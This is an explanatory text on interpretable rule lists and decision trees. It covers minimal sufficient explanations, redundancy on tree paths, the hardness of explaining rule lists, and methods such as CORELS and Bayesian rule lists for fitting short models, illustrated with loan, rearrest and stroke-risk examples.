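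The format doesn't limit the length of a list, either. Rivest showed in 1987 that decision lists with no limit on the length of their rules can express any Boolean function, meaning any way of assigning "yes" or "no" to combinations of yes/no features. The crudest method is to write one rule for every combination, which takes 2^20 rules, or just over a million, for 20 features. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use a more compact translation in one of their proofs. They start from a model written as a series of requirements of the form "at least one of these must be true", turn each requirement into a rule that refuses anyone who meets none of the alternatives, and approve everyone who is left. Someone could therefore rewrite a black box with yes/no inputs as a rule list without making it any easier to understand, so a vendor who calls a product a rule list is describing only its syntax.

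### Minimal sufficient explanations

A more reliable way to count is to start from the decision and find out which facts about the applicant are enough to guarantee it. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a precise definition. Let v be the case, with the value vᵢ for feature i, and let f(v) be the model's prediction. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if

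f(x) = f(v) for every case x in which xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S.

In other words, once the features in S have the applicant's values, the other features can take any values at all and the prediction stays the same. A sufficient explanation is minimal if it has no spare members, so that for each feature j in S,

f(x) ≠ f(v) for some case x in which xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S except j.

For the refused applicant, the low income and the high debts form a minimal sufficient explanation. If her income could be anything, rule 2 might approve her, and if her debts could be anything, she might reach the end of the list and be approved. A minimal sufficient explanation is also called an *abductive explanation*, a *prime implicant explanation* or a *sufficient reason*.

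"Every case" includes cases that will never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment. Marques-Silva acknowledges this as a possible criticism of some of his own tests, and says that later work that took background knowledge into account found less negative results on average. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) describe a way to compute explanations that accepts constraints to exclude impossible combinations. A set of features that was sufficient remains sufficient when these cases are excluded, and it may be possible to remove more features from it.

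The definition also fixes each feature at its exact value. "Your income is $35,000" is less informative than "your income is $40,000 or less", although both may guarantee the refusal. For trees, Izza and colleagues therefore use the conditions on the path instead of the applicant's values. In one of their examples, about reoffending, the explanation then gives an age between 18 and 25 instead of exactly 25.

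The standard method for finding a minimal sufficient explanation is to delete features one at a time:

1. Start with all the features. Together they are always sufficient, because only cases identical to the applicant's match on every one.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction.
3. If they do, discard the feature. If they don't, keep it.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

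The method needs to check each feature only once. Adding features to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, so every subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient. A feature that was needed alongside nine others is therefore still needed when only three of them remain. With ten features, the method takes 10 checks, while a search through every subset would take 1,024.

The resulting explanation is minimal in the sense that no feature can be removed from it, but another explanation of the same decision may be shorter. Which explanation the method finds depends on the order in which it tries the features.

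### A six-rule list with two answers

Marques-Silva illustrates the problem with a list over six features, each of which is 0 or 1:

1. If features 1 and 3 are both 1, predict 1.
2. Otherwise, if features 2, 4 and 6 are all 1, predict 0.
3. Otherwise, if feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1, predict 1.
4. Otherwise, if features 4 and 6 are both 1, predict 0.
5. Otherwise, if features 1 and 3 are both 0, predict 1.
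6. Otherwise, if feature 6 is 1, predict 0.

Any case that is left gets the prediction 1.

In the case (0,1,0,1,0,1), features 2, 4 and 6 are 1 and the others are 0. Rule 1 doesn't apply, rule 2 does, and the prediction is 0. Rule 2's condition, that features 2, 4 and 6 are all 1, is the natural explanation but not a sufficient one. Another case with the same three values might also have features 1 and 3 equal to 1, and then rule 1 would apply first and predict 1.

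To prevent this, the explanation has to include feature 1 or feature 3. If it includes feature 3, which is 0, neither rule 1 nor rule 3 can apply. As long as features 4 and 6 are 1, the prediction is then 0, because rule 2 applies if feature 2 is 1 and rule 4 applies if it isn't. So features 3, 4 and 6 are sufficient, and the explanation can leave out feature 2 even though rule 2 contains it.

If the explanation includes feature 1 instead, it must also include feature 2. With feature 1 at 0, rule 1 can't apply, but feature 3 can now be 1, and rule 3 would then predict 1. Only rule 2 can prevent that, by applying first, and it needs feature 2. The second minimal explanation is therefore features 1, 2, 4 and 6.

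The deletion method finds one or the other, depending on the order in which it tries the features. If it goes from 1 to 6, it discards features 1 and 2, must then keep feature 3, and ends with {3,4,6}. If it goes from 6 down to 1, it keeps feature 6, discards 5, keeps 4 and discards 3. It must then keep both 2 and 1, so it ends with {1,2,4,6}. It finds the longer explanation whenever it tries feature 3 before both 1 and 2, which happens in a third of all orders.

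Marques-Silva defines a feature as irrelevant if it appears in no minimal sufficient explanation. Feature 2 appears in {1,2,4,6}, so it is not irrelevant in this example, although he calls it that. It is not needed once feature 3 is in the explanation, but that is a weaker claim than irrelevance. Only feature 5, which the list never uses, is irrelevant. Features 4 and 6 are in both explanations, which makes them *necessary* in Marques-Silva's terms.

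Whoever chooses the order also has some choice over the reasons. If feature 3 were an applicant's age, a lender who preferred not to mention age could try removing it first, and the letter would truthfully give four other reasons. The lender couldn't hide features 4 and 6 in this way. An auditor can ask for the order, or for all the minimal explanations of a sample of decisions. A bank can also use the order to help its customers, by first trying to remove the features that applicants can't change, so that the explanation keeps those they can change where possible. It should use the same order for everyone, or two applicants with identical records might receive different reasons.

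The rule that decides a case can also have more conditions than it needs. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a list of seven rules and a default. The list predicts 1 whenever features 1 and 2 are both 1 or features 3 and 4 are both 1. In the case (1,0,1,1), the rule that applies has four conditions, one for each feature, but the conditions on features 3 and 4 are sufficient, so the other two are redundant. In the six-rule list, the printed rule and the shorter explanation each had three conditions, but not the same three, so an auditor who only counted conditions would not have noticed a problem.

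### Redundant answers on a tree path

The path to a leaf in a decision tree is never missing conditions, because it contains every answer that led there. It is therefore always a sufficient explanation, but it may include conditions that aren't needed. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote him in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, their first paper to dispute this.

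One of their examples is a tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis. It tests humidity first. If the humidity is normal, the tree predicts "yes". If it is high, the tree then tests the sky, predicting "yes" for "overcast" and "no" for "rain" or "sunny". On a humid, overcast day, the path gives two reasons for predicting "yes", high humidity and an overcast sky. But an overcast sky leads to "yes" whatever the humidity. Humidity is on the path only because it affects the prediction on days that aren't overcast.

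Even a well-trained tree can have this kind of redundancy. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who shows at least one of twelve warning signs. A tree must check the signs one at a time, so an applicant whose only warning sign is checked last has a path of eleven "no" answers and one "yes", although the "yes" alone is enough to explain the refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that exactly represents such a policy has a path like this, whatever the order of the questions. With m warning signs, the longest path is therefore m times as long as its explanation. A rule list avoids this redundancy because it can represent the policy as twelve rules of one condition each, and the rule that applies is exactly the explanation.

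Marques-Silva's most detailed example is a tree about tic-tac-toe positions, which came from a training method designed to produce small, accurate trees. Its five features record whether there is a cross in the centre and in each of the four corners. Suppose that, of these five squares, only the two right-hand corners have crosses. The path to the prediction, which is 1, uses all five features, but the crosses in those two corners are sufficient for that prediction.

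We can check this by looking only at the three paths that lead to the other prediction. One applies only when there is no cross in the bottom right, and the other two apply only when there is no cross in the top right. The two crosses therefore rule out all three paths, and removing either cross from the explanation makes at least one path possible again. The table gives the result for all eight paths. Redundancy is the share of a path's features that the prediction does not need.

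| Answers on the path | Prediction | Minimal sufficient explanation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 no | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0% |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 no | 0 | 1, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 yes | 1 | 3, 5 | 60% |
| 1 no, 2 no, 3 yes, 4 yes | 1 | 3, 4 | 50% |
| 1 no, 2 yes, 4 no, 5 no | 0 | 1, 4, 5 | 25% |
| 1 no, 2 yes, 4 no, 5 yes | 1 | 2, 5 | 50% |
| 1 no, 2 yes, 4 yes | 1 | 2, 4 | 33% |
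| 1 yes | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Marques-Silva's own table gives 40% and 60% for two of the paths with four features. The correct figures are 25% (one redundant feature out of four) and 50% (two out of four). The corrected figures agree with Izza and colleagues' summary of the same tree, in which redundancy on the affected paths ranges from 25% to 60% and averages 43%.

The explanations also reveal a simple rule that is hard to see in the tree. The tree predicts 1 if there is a cross in the centre, or if there is at least one corner cross on each diagonal. This rule replaces all eight leaves, much as the checkpoint participants replaced theirs with a rule of their own. A reader who followed only the five-answer path would probably never notice it.

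Some positions also have an explanation that uses features outside the path. If all four corners have crosses and the centre doesn't, the path contains features 1, 2 and 4, and its minimal explanation is {2,4}. The set {3,5} is also sufficient, though the path tests neither feature. Izza and colleagues leave such explanations aside because they don't hold for every input that reaches that leaf. This lets a bank send the same letter to everyone at the same leaf.

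### How much redundancy there is in practice

Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees that other people published in textbooks, surveys and papers, each with at least one path that contains a redundant feature. The share of such paths in a tree ranges from 11% to 80%. They describe their bibliography as non-exhaustive, so we can't infer from these figures how common redundancy is among published trees in general. Eight of the 24 trees have only three leaves and no path longer than two questions, so removing the redundancy from a path would leave a reader one fewer condition to read. The largest, a medical tree with 20 leaves, has redundancy on 65% of its paths. Izza and colleagues worry that a physician who reads such a path may look at the wrong symptoms.

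Redundancy also occurs in trees from methods that search for the best compromise between accuracy and size. Four such trees gave these results:

| Data | Leaves | Paths with redundant features | Share of possible cases on those paths | Average redundancy on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 (test problem) | 7 | 57% | 41% | 33% |
| Monk 2 (test problem) | 9 | 55% | 48% | 31% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 8 | 75% | 37% | 43% |
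| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5 | 60% | 37% | 33% |

These methods minimise the size of the whole tree. Even the smallest possible tree can have long paths for some cases, as with the twelve warning signs.

The share of paths with redundant features overstates how often a reader would encounter them. In the tic-tac-toe tree, six of the eight paths have redundant features, but half of all combinations have a cross in the centre and are classified after one question. Even the share of possible cases is only a rough guide, because it weights every combination of values equally, while real applicants resemble one another. A bank can get a better figure by running the deletion method on last year's applicants.

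Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. With Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, they limited each path to six questions. On average, 32.1% of its trees' paths had redundant features, and those paths covered 20.1% of the possible cases. With the other program, ITI, which had no such limit, the averages were 46.9% and 37.7%. The share of paths with redundant features ranged from 86% in the Interpretable AI tree for data on cars to zero in a 61-leaf tree for handwritten digits. The digits tree probably had none because it has ten possible predictions. An answer is redundant only if changing it can't lead to a different prediction, and with ten predictions it usually can.

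The reductions were largest in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 questions, but its minimal explanations had only five or six features. Part of this reduction comes from merging tests of the same feature, which ITI often repeats on one path. A path in another tree had ten questions and 39 minimal explanations, each with two to four features.

For rule lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva measured the length and number of explanations but not the share of redundant conditions. They used CN2, an older learning algorithm, to train 360 lists from 72 datasets, each with 6 to 2,055 rules. Minimal sufficient explanations averaged between 1 and 15.8 features, depending on the dataset. Most cases had only one such explanation, although the average in one dataset was 22.7. They also computed the smallest sets of features whose change would flip the prediction, and these never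 averaged more than 2.8 features. In these lists, an applicant therefore has less to read when asking what would have changed the result than when asking what guaranteed it.

The use of CN2 limits how far these results apply. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva considered newer methods that aim for sparse lists but rejected them, partly because they produced only a couple of rules with a few conditions in total, which left little to explain. The results therefore describe long lists and give no reason to expect 15-feature explanations from a list of three rules.

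### Why lists are harder to explain than trees

Each step of the deletion method checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. This check is easy in a tree. A program starts at the top and follows the applicant's answer when a question is about a kept feature, or every branch when it is about a dropped one. If any of these paths ends at a leaf with a different prediction, the remaining features are insufficient.

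Each check takes at most one pass through the tree, so the time to find an explanation is at most proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. The method therefore runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. In the experiments, Interpretable AI took 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and removing the redundancy from all the tree's paths took 0.06 seconds. Finding the shortest explanation is harder, even for trees, than finding one from which nothing can be removed.

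For rule lists, finding even one minimal sufficient explanation is *NP-hard*. This means that a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for a large family of problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

The economical translation described earlier shows why finding a minimal sufficient explanation is hard. It turns a logical puzzle with many requirements of the form "at least one of these must be true" into a list that refuses anyone who violates a requirement and approves everyone else. If the puzzle has no solution, the list refuses everybody, so the minimal sufficient explanation for any refusal is empty, because no fact about the applicant made a difference. If the puzzle has a solution, the list approves someone, so the explanation for any refusal must contain at least one feature. A fast way of explaining lists would therefore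 also be a fast way of telling whether such puzzles have solutions, which is the best-known of the hard problems.

The fast method for trees can't be applied directly to rule lists, even though every rule list is a one-sided tree, as Rudin and colleagues remark. The method needs questions about one feature at a time, while a question in a rule list's tree can combine several conditions, as in "Are features 2, 4 and 6 all 1?" Splitting the combined questions may make the tree enormously larger than the list. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that explaining rule sets is at least as hard as explaining rule lists.

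In practice, they could still explain their lists. They translated each check into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The formulas had up to 15,340 variables and almost four million clauses. The solver-based programs ran on a laptop with a limit of half an hour per list, and they found every minimal sufficient explanation of every case in all 360 datasets.

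Hardness results concern the worst possible lists, such as one built from a difficult puzzle. Lists learned from data are rarely that hard, and solvers can rule out huge numbers of combinations as soon as they find a contradiction. A bank with a rule list can therefore expect to compute its explanations, though it has no guarantee for the next list it trains. If a vendor claims that its rule list is too complex to explain exactly, it is worth testing the list with a solver before accepting the claim.

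### Whether redundancy does any harm

Marques-Silva and his co-workers conclude that trees and lists should not count as interpretable just because of their form, and that they need explaining like other models. This one group made all the measurements, but that is a minor worry because anyone can check a redundant path by hand. The group's conclusions from the measurements are more open to dispute.

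People who recommend interpretable models can argue that redundancy is harmless in a small tree. A redundant path is still true and guarantees the prediction. If one of its three conditions is unnecessary, the reader loses perhaps a second or two.

Marques-Silva anticipates this defence and replies that if redundancy were acceptable, giving all the features as the explanation would be equally acceptable. He adds that large, deep trees are used in practice, and that redundant features can make an explanation exceed the small number of items people can handle.

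The first reply shows that an explanation can be true and sufficient without being good, since a list of all 130 inputs would be both. It doesn't establish his stronger claim that every redundant feature is unacceptable. A bank that has tested its readers and set a limit of six conditions can accept a path of three answers, one of them redundant, and still reject a list of 130. His point about large trees is stronger, because a path of 40 questions would exceed any plausible limit, while an explanation of five or six features might not.

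Some of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". Marques-Silva equates it with explanations that are short and contain nothing redundant. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva call a model uninterpretable if the justification it gives for even one case can be arbitrarily longer than a rigorous explanation. The tree for the twelve warning signs fails that standard, although one sentence is enough to explain its policy. Rudin and colleagues, who define interpretability by constraints that suit the subject, would have no reason to reject the tree. Redundancy measures the burden of reading one decision, so a model with redundant paths may still be easy to understand as a whole.

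Full paths can be longer than minimal explanations, but they are easier to check. An applicant with a printed copy of the tree can check her path by tracing it. To check a minimal explanation, she has to make sure that it rules out every path to a different prediction. That meant looking at three paths in the tic-tac-toe tree, but one of the trees that Izza and colleagues explained has 9,969 nodes, and for a tree that size she would have to trust the software. Where readers may want to verify a decision, a bank can print the whole path and highlight the answers in the minimal explanation.

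A redundant answer does more harm when it misleads. The refused applicant in the loan example might conclude that her clean record counted against her, and the tennis player might conclude that high humidity is a reason to play. A path of two answers can give a false impression as easily as a path of forty, so keeping the tree small doesn't prevent this. Removing the redundancy from a tree takes a fraction of a second, so computing time is hardly a reason to leave it in.

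For rule lists, the more urgent problem is that the printed rule can omit conditions that affect the decision. Anyone given such a rule as an explanation can ask whether another person could meet all its conditions and still get a different decision. If so, the explanation is incomplete, however short and clear it is. Adding the missing conditions may make it longer than the limit, and the deletion method can't always shorten it enough. If a minimal sufficient explanation still has 15 features, the bank can train a shorter model or accept an explanation that holds for most similar applicants but not all.

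## Fitting a rule model short enough to read

A learning algorithm that minimises only training errors will keep adding rules as long as each one corrects at least one more case. With records of thousands of applicants, the model can grow to hundreds of rules. To get a short model, the modeller has to penalise length during training.

### A price on every rule

The simplest way is to charge for each rule. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give every rule list a score and look for the list with the lowest one:

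score = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule except the final "otherwise", and it sets how many errors a rule counts as. With 1,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, each rule adds as much to the score as 10 errors, so adding a rule lowers the score only if it corrects more than 10 further cases.

Suppose a bank has to choose between a list of 3 rules that makes 340 errors in 1,000 cases and a list of 10 rules that makes 320. With λ at 0.01, the short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one scores 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42. Lower is better, so the bank should choose the short list. The seven extra rules would have to correct more than 70 errors to give the long list the better score, but they correct only 20. If the bank lowers λ to 0.001, each rule adds only as much to the score as one error. The scores become 0.343 and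 0.330, and the long list is better. The two lists score the same when λ is about 0.0029, which is 20 errors in 1,000 divided by seven rules.

The bank can't determine the right λ from the data alone. The short list makes 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 training cases, and someone has to decide whether a readable model is worth those errors. If the bank has already tested how much its readers can follow, it can raise λ until the model fits that limit, then record how many errors this added. It should count those errors on records it kept out of training, because a rule that corrects only a few training cases may reflect chance and not improve decisions about new applicants.

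The penalty for each rule also limits the model in advance. A list with no rules makes the same prediction for everyone. If it predicts the more common outcome, it is wrong at most half the time, so it scores at most 0.5. At λ = 0.01, a list with more than 50 rules has a penalty above 0.5 even if it makes no errors, so it can't be the best. Angelino and colleagues also prove that every rule in the best list must decide at least a share λ of the cases, here 1%. Otherwise, deleting the rule would improve the score.

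### Searching for the best list

Even a modest number of candidate rules can be combined into an enormous number of lists. CORELS, a program by Angelino and colleagues, starts from candidate rules that another procedure has collected from the data. One of their problems had about 122 candidates with one or two conditions each, enough to form 25 billion lists of up to five rules.

CORELS uses *branch and bound* to avoid checking most of the possible rule lists. It builds lists from the top down, and later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, because they apply only to the cases that are left. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.37, and a new list begins with two rules that misclassify 355 of the 1,000 cases. Every list that begins with those two rules must score at least 0.375, which is 0.355 for the mistakes plus 0.02 for the two rules. That is worse than 0.37, so CORELS discards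 all of those lists without checking them individually.

Other shortcuts reduce the search further. If two lists begin with the same rules in a different order, CORELS extends only the better one. If some cases have identical features but different outcomes, every model must get some of them wrong. CORELS includes these errors when it calculates how good a list could become.

When nothing is left to examine, the best list found is provably optimal. With the 122 candidates, CORELS took about 36 seconds and evaluated 28 million beginnings of lists. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. The proof covers only performance on the training data and lists made from the candidate rules, so a list containing a three-condition rule might have done better.

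Longer lists take much more time to search. Angelino and colleagues used records of 29,595 people whom New York police had stopped and then frisked or searched, and predicted whether officers would find a weapon:

| Price per rule (λ) | Rules in the best list | Average time to find it and prove it best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 27 minutes |

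On a larger set of police records, CORELS was compared with a model that Goel and colleagues had shortened after training. They began with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut it to 98, kept the three with the largest weights, and rounded those weights to whole numbers. To recover about as many weapons as the best CORELS list, which had about five rules, their model needed searches in over 30% of the stops, while the CORELS list needed them in well under 25%. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a model fitted to be short can be better than a long model with most of its parts removed.

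### Three rules for predicting rearrest

The best-known CORELS list predicts whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years. The data come from ProPublica and cover 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial. With λ = 0.005, CORELS produced this list or an equivalent one in seven of ten training runs, each on a different nine-tenths of the records:

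1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict yes.

The prediction for everyone else is no. The lists from the other three runs also predicted yes for people aged 23–25 with two or three convictions.

On people left out of training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from one test group to another, so this difference doesn't show that the lists are more accurate. A shorter list that used only age and convictions did about as well.

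The rearrest list also avoids the problem of unwritten conditions. All three rules predict yes, so their order makes no difference, and any rule that applies is enough to explain a "yes". Explaining a "no" takes two or three facts. For a 30-year-old with one conviction, the first two rules don't apply because of the person's age, and the third doesn't apply because there is only one conviction.

These results make it hard to defend a tool with over 130 questions, at least for this county. But they don't show that three rules predict rearrest well. Both models are wrong about a third of the time, and predicting "no" for everybody would be right 54% of the time, since 46% of the people faced a new charge. CORELS also had an advantage because it learned from local records that included the outcomes, while the COMPAS scores were made before the outcomes were known. The comparison also counts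 every COMPAS score of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a "yes", which ignores any information in the difference between a 5 and a 10.

Two models can be right equally often about different people, so equal accuracy doesn't mean that COMPAS works like the list. It also doesn't make the list fair, since both models wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues point out that the black people in these records were younger and had longer criminal histories on average, and the list uses both age and criminal history. They say it is unclear whether their lists are fair, but that fairness is easier to debate when everyone can read the model. They also warn against using the lists to make policy, because the lists don't identify causes or account for how much harm each kind of error does.

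### Limits on conditions and overlap

CORELS penalizes the number of rules in a list but not the number of conditions in each rule. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) introduces *Bayesian rule lists*, a method that controls both. The modeller states roughly how many rules the list should have and how many conditions each rule should contain. The method uses these expectations to give every possible list a starting probability, then adjusts that probability according to how well the list fits the data. The program searches for probable lists by repeatedly adding, removing or moving a rule at random.

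They used it to predict strokes in 12,586 patients during the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. There were 4,148 possible predictors. One of the resulting lists was:

| Rule | Stroke risk |
|---|---|
| If one side of the body is paralysed and the patient is over 60 | 58.9% |
| Otherwise, if the patient has had a cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Otherwise, if the patient has had a "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
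| Otherwise, if a carotid artery is blocked or narrowed, without infarction | 15.8% |
| Otherwise, if consciousness is altered and the patient is over 60 | 16.0% |
| Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

The researchers asked for about three rules with one condition each but got six rules and a default, because strong evidence in the data can outweigh the starting expectations. A modeller with a firm limit on size therefore has to check the fitted model.

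Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a patient who later had a stroke gets a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. It was 0.756 for the rule lists, 0.721 for CHADS₂, a score doctors already use, and 0.774 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Averaging the predictions of many probable lists raised the lists' accuracy to 0.775, but they acknowledge that the averaged model is no longer interpretable.

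Rules in a set can also overlap. If an applicant fits both a rule for approval and a rule for refusal, the reader can't tell which one decides. The interpretable decision sets of Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec aim to prevent this, and their study found that readers described decision boundaries better with sets than with lists. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), their method collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, then chooses rules that are short, accurate and non-overlapping. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) also aim for rules that cover as many cases as possible.

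*TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) gets short rules from a neural network by limiting how many inputs each node uses. A node with four yes/no inputs has only 16 possible input combinations, so a table can list its output for every one, and a standard procedure turns the table into a compact logical formula. The rules are therefore an exact translation of the network. The researchers report that, on 28 datasets, the method predicted better than existing methods and used simpler rules.

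### Short trees

The usual way to build a decision tree is to pick the question that best separates the outcomes, split the cases, and repeat in each group. This method is called *greedy* because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. Suppose homeowners tend to default on short loans and tenants on long ones, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither home ownership nor loan length predicts default by itself, so a greedy method may pass over both, build a large tree from weaker questions, and miss a small tree that uses these two.

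Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole, often with branch and bound, but the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) search thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice does less harm. They report that their method is orders of magnitude faster than fully optimal methods, with a negligible loss in performance. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) addresses numerical features, and *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) addresses larger problems. Even an optimal tree can have redundant answers on its paths, so a bank that uses one still needs to shorten the explanations it sends out.

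### Lists compared with sets

A bank that wants a short rule model also has to choose its form. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, give an example of eight cases that this list classifies perfectly:

1. If A, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if B, predict no.
3. Otherwise, if C, predict yes.

Any remaining case gets the prediction "no". Yu and colleagues count each condition and each prediction as one part. By that count, the list has 7 parts, and the smallest set of rules for the same cases has 11.

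A rule set can give shorter explanations than a rule list. For a decision made by a set, Yu and colleagues count only the length of the rule that applies, or the average length if several rules apply and agree. If no rule applies, they count the whole set. For a list, they count the rule that applies and all the conditions in the earlier rules.

They compared the two forms on 71 datasets, first with models that fit the training data perfectly and then with sparse models that trade accuracy for size:

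| | Perfect list | Perfect set | Sparse list | Sparse set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model size | 9.1 | 23.3 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Average explanation size | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Average accuracy on new cases | about 80% | about 80% | 69.9% | 67.6% |

Lists were smaller than sets in both comparisons, but they gave shorter explanations only when the models were sparse. Yu and colleagues conclude that sets are preferable for perfect models and lists for sparse ones. A likely reason is that explaining a prediction from a sparse list means ruling out very few earlier rules, while a sparse set leaves more cases that no rule covers, and explaining each of those requires the whole set.

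Counting every earlier condition puts long lists at a disadvantage, since one false condition is enough to rule out an earlier rule. The sparse models are also extremely small, averaging 2.4 parts. Even a list with a single one-condition rule and a default has three, so many of the lists probably made the same prediction for everyone. This is unsurprising, because each part carried the same penalty as misclassifying 5% of the training cases.

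The drop in accuracy from about 80% to below 70% suggests that sparsity may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show exactly by how much, because the two figures cover different selections of problems. Those for perfect models come only from problems that all the competing methods could solve within half an hour. On the same problems, CORELS was faster but usually less accurate than Yu's sparse lists, perhaps because it penalizes the number of rules rather than the number of conditions.

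These results favour a list if a bank's limit allows only a few conditions, and a set if the bank needs a longer model and mostly explains single decisions. If all the rules make the same prediction, the bank doesn't have to choose, because the model is both a list and a set, as the rearrest list is.

### Why a short model may be accurate enough

The rearrest list was as accurate as its competitors, and the stroke list was only slightly worse than the best of them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why this may happen often. They define the *Rashomon set* as all the models of a given kind whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If the best model is wrong in 34% of training cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 35%. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*,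 in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

They argue that if the Rashomon set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose there are 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and they are scattered at random, the chance that at least one simple model is that good exceeds 99%. If only 0.1% of the models are that good, reaching the same probability takes about 5,156 simple ones.

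Semenova and colleagues admit that the random scattering is artificial. Short rule lists are a particular kind of model and might all be bad at a given task. A more realistic version of the argument requires that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that models close to each other have similar errors.

The argument also requires a reason to expect a large Rashomon set, and in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) identify randomness in outcomes as one. Whether someone commits a crime within two years may depend on whether he happens to find a job, which isn't in his record. The more random the outcomes are, the more a complex model picks up accidents of the training data and fails on new cases. Analysts who test for this then choose simpler models. As the researchers added more errors to the recorded outcomes in four datasets,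 the standard test led them to choose shallower trees. They also report, for 19 datasets, that when models are simpler, a larger share of them are close to the best of their kind.

However, noise mostly removes the long model's advantage, without making the short model any better. A bank whose short and long models are equally accurate may lack the information that would predict default, and with better records the long model might be more accurate.

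Nobody can check directly whether the conditions hold, because they depend on cases that haven't happened yet. Rudin and colleagues recommend an indirect test that Semenova and colleagues proposed, which is to train several very different kinds of model and see whether they perform about equally well. If they do, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. The rearrest data pass this test, since eight other learning methods, including random forests, did not differ significantly from CORELS. The test only shows whether the search is worth trying, so the bank still has to fit the short model and measure its accuracy.

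### When a short model loses accuracy

The argument is weakest when outcomes follow exactly from complicated rules. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also mentions this exception. Letham and colleagues tested their method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where it had to tell whether X had won. There are eight ways to get three in a row, and their rule lists contained all eight and made no mistakes. A list that leaves one out misclassifies every board that X won by that line alone. Two standard greedy tree methods reached only 94% and 90% accuracy.

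Many businesses want to imitate decisions that people make by following a detailed policy, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. Like tic-tac-toe outcomes, these decisions contain little randomness. A three-rule summary of a policy with forty exceptions will be wrong about many of the people the exceptions apply to, and a large λ will remove those exceptions because each affects only a few cases.

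Most of the evidence that short models can match complex ones comes from one group of researchers. Rudin is a co-author of the papers by Letham, Angelino, Semenova and Babbar and their colleagues. Many of their comparisons use public problems or standard benchmarks, but they concern noisy data about people, where the group's own theory predicts that short models lose the least accuracy. Someone with a different kind of data has less reason to expect the same result.

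### Warning signs in a short model

Some short models still explain poorly. One sign is that the rules change when the bank retrains the model on a different part of its records. With λ = 0.005, CORELS found nearly the same rearrest rules each time, but Angelino and colleagues report that the lists became less stable with a smaller λ. Letham and colleagues also found considerable overlap between their stroke lists, and they contrast this with decision trees, which are notorious for changing entirely after small changes in the data.

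An unstable list may still predict well, because a large Rashomon set contains many different lists that are about equally accurate. But their rules can differ, so one list might reject an applicant because of her debts and another because she recently changed jobs. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model, but neither would show that debts or job changes make borrowers risky.

A model with few rules can still be hard to read if each rule contains too much. If the penalty counts only rules, a rule with five conditions gets the same penalty as a rule with one. CORELS avoids this only because its candidate rules are short. Conditions can also become complicated. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, allow a condition to compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. They report simpler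 models with the same error on ten datasets. But most applicants couldn't check a condition such as "0.4 × income − 0.7 × debts + 900 × years in the job is at least 10,000" without a calculator. It is therefore worth counting a model's conditions, features and weights as well as its rules.

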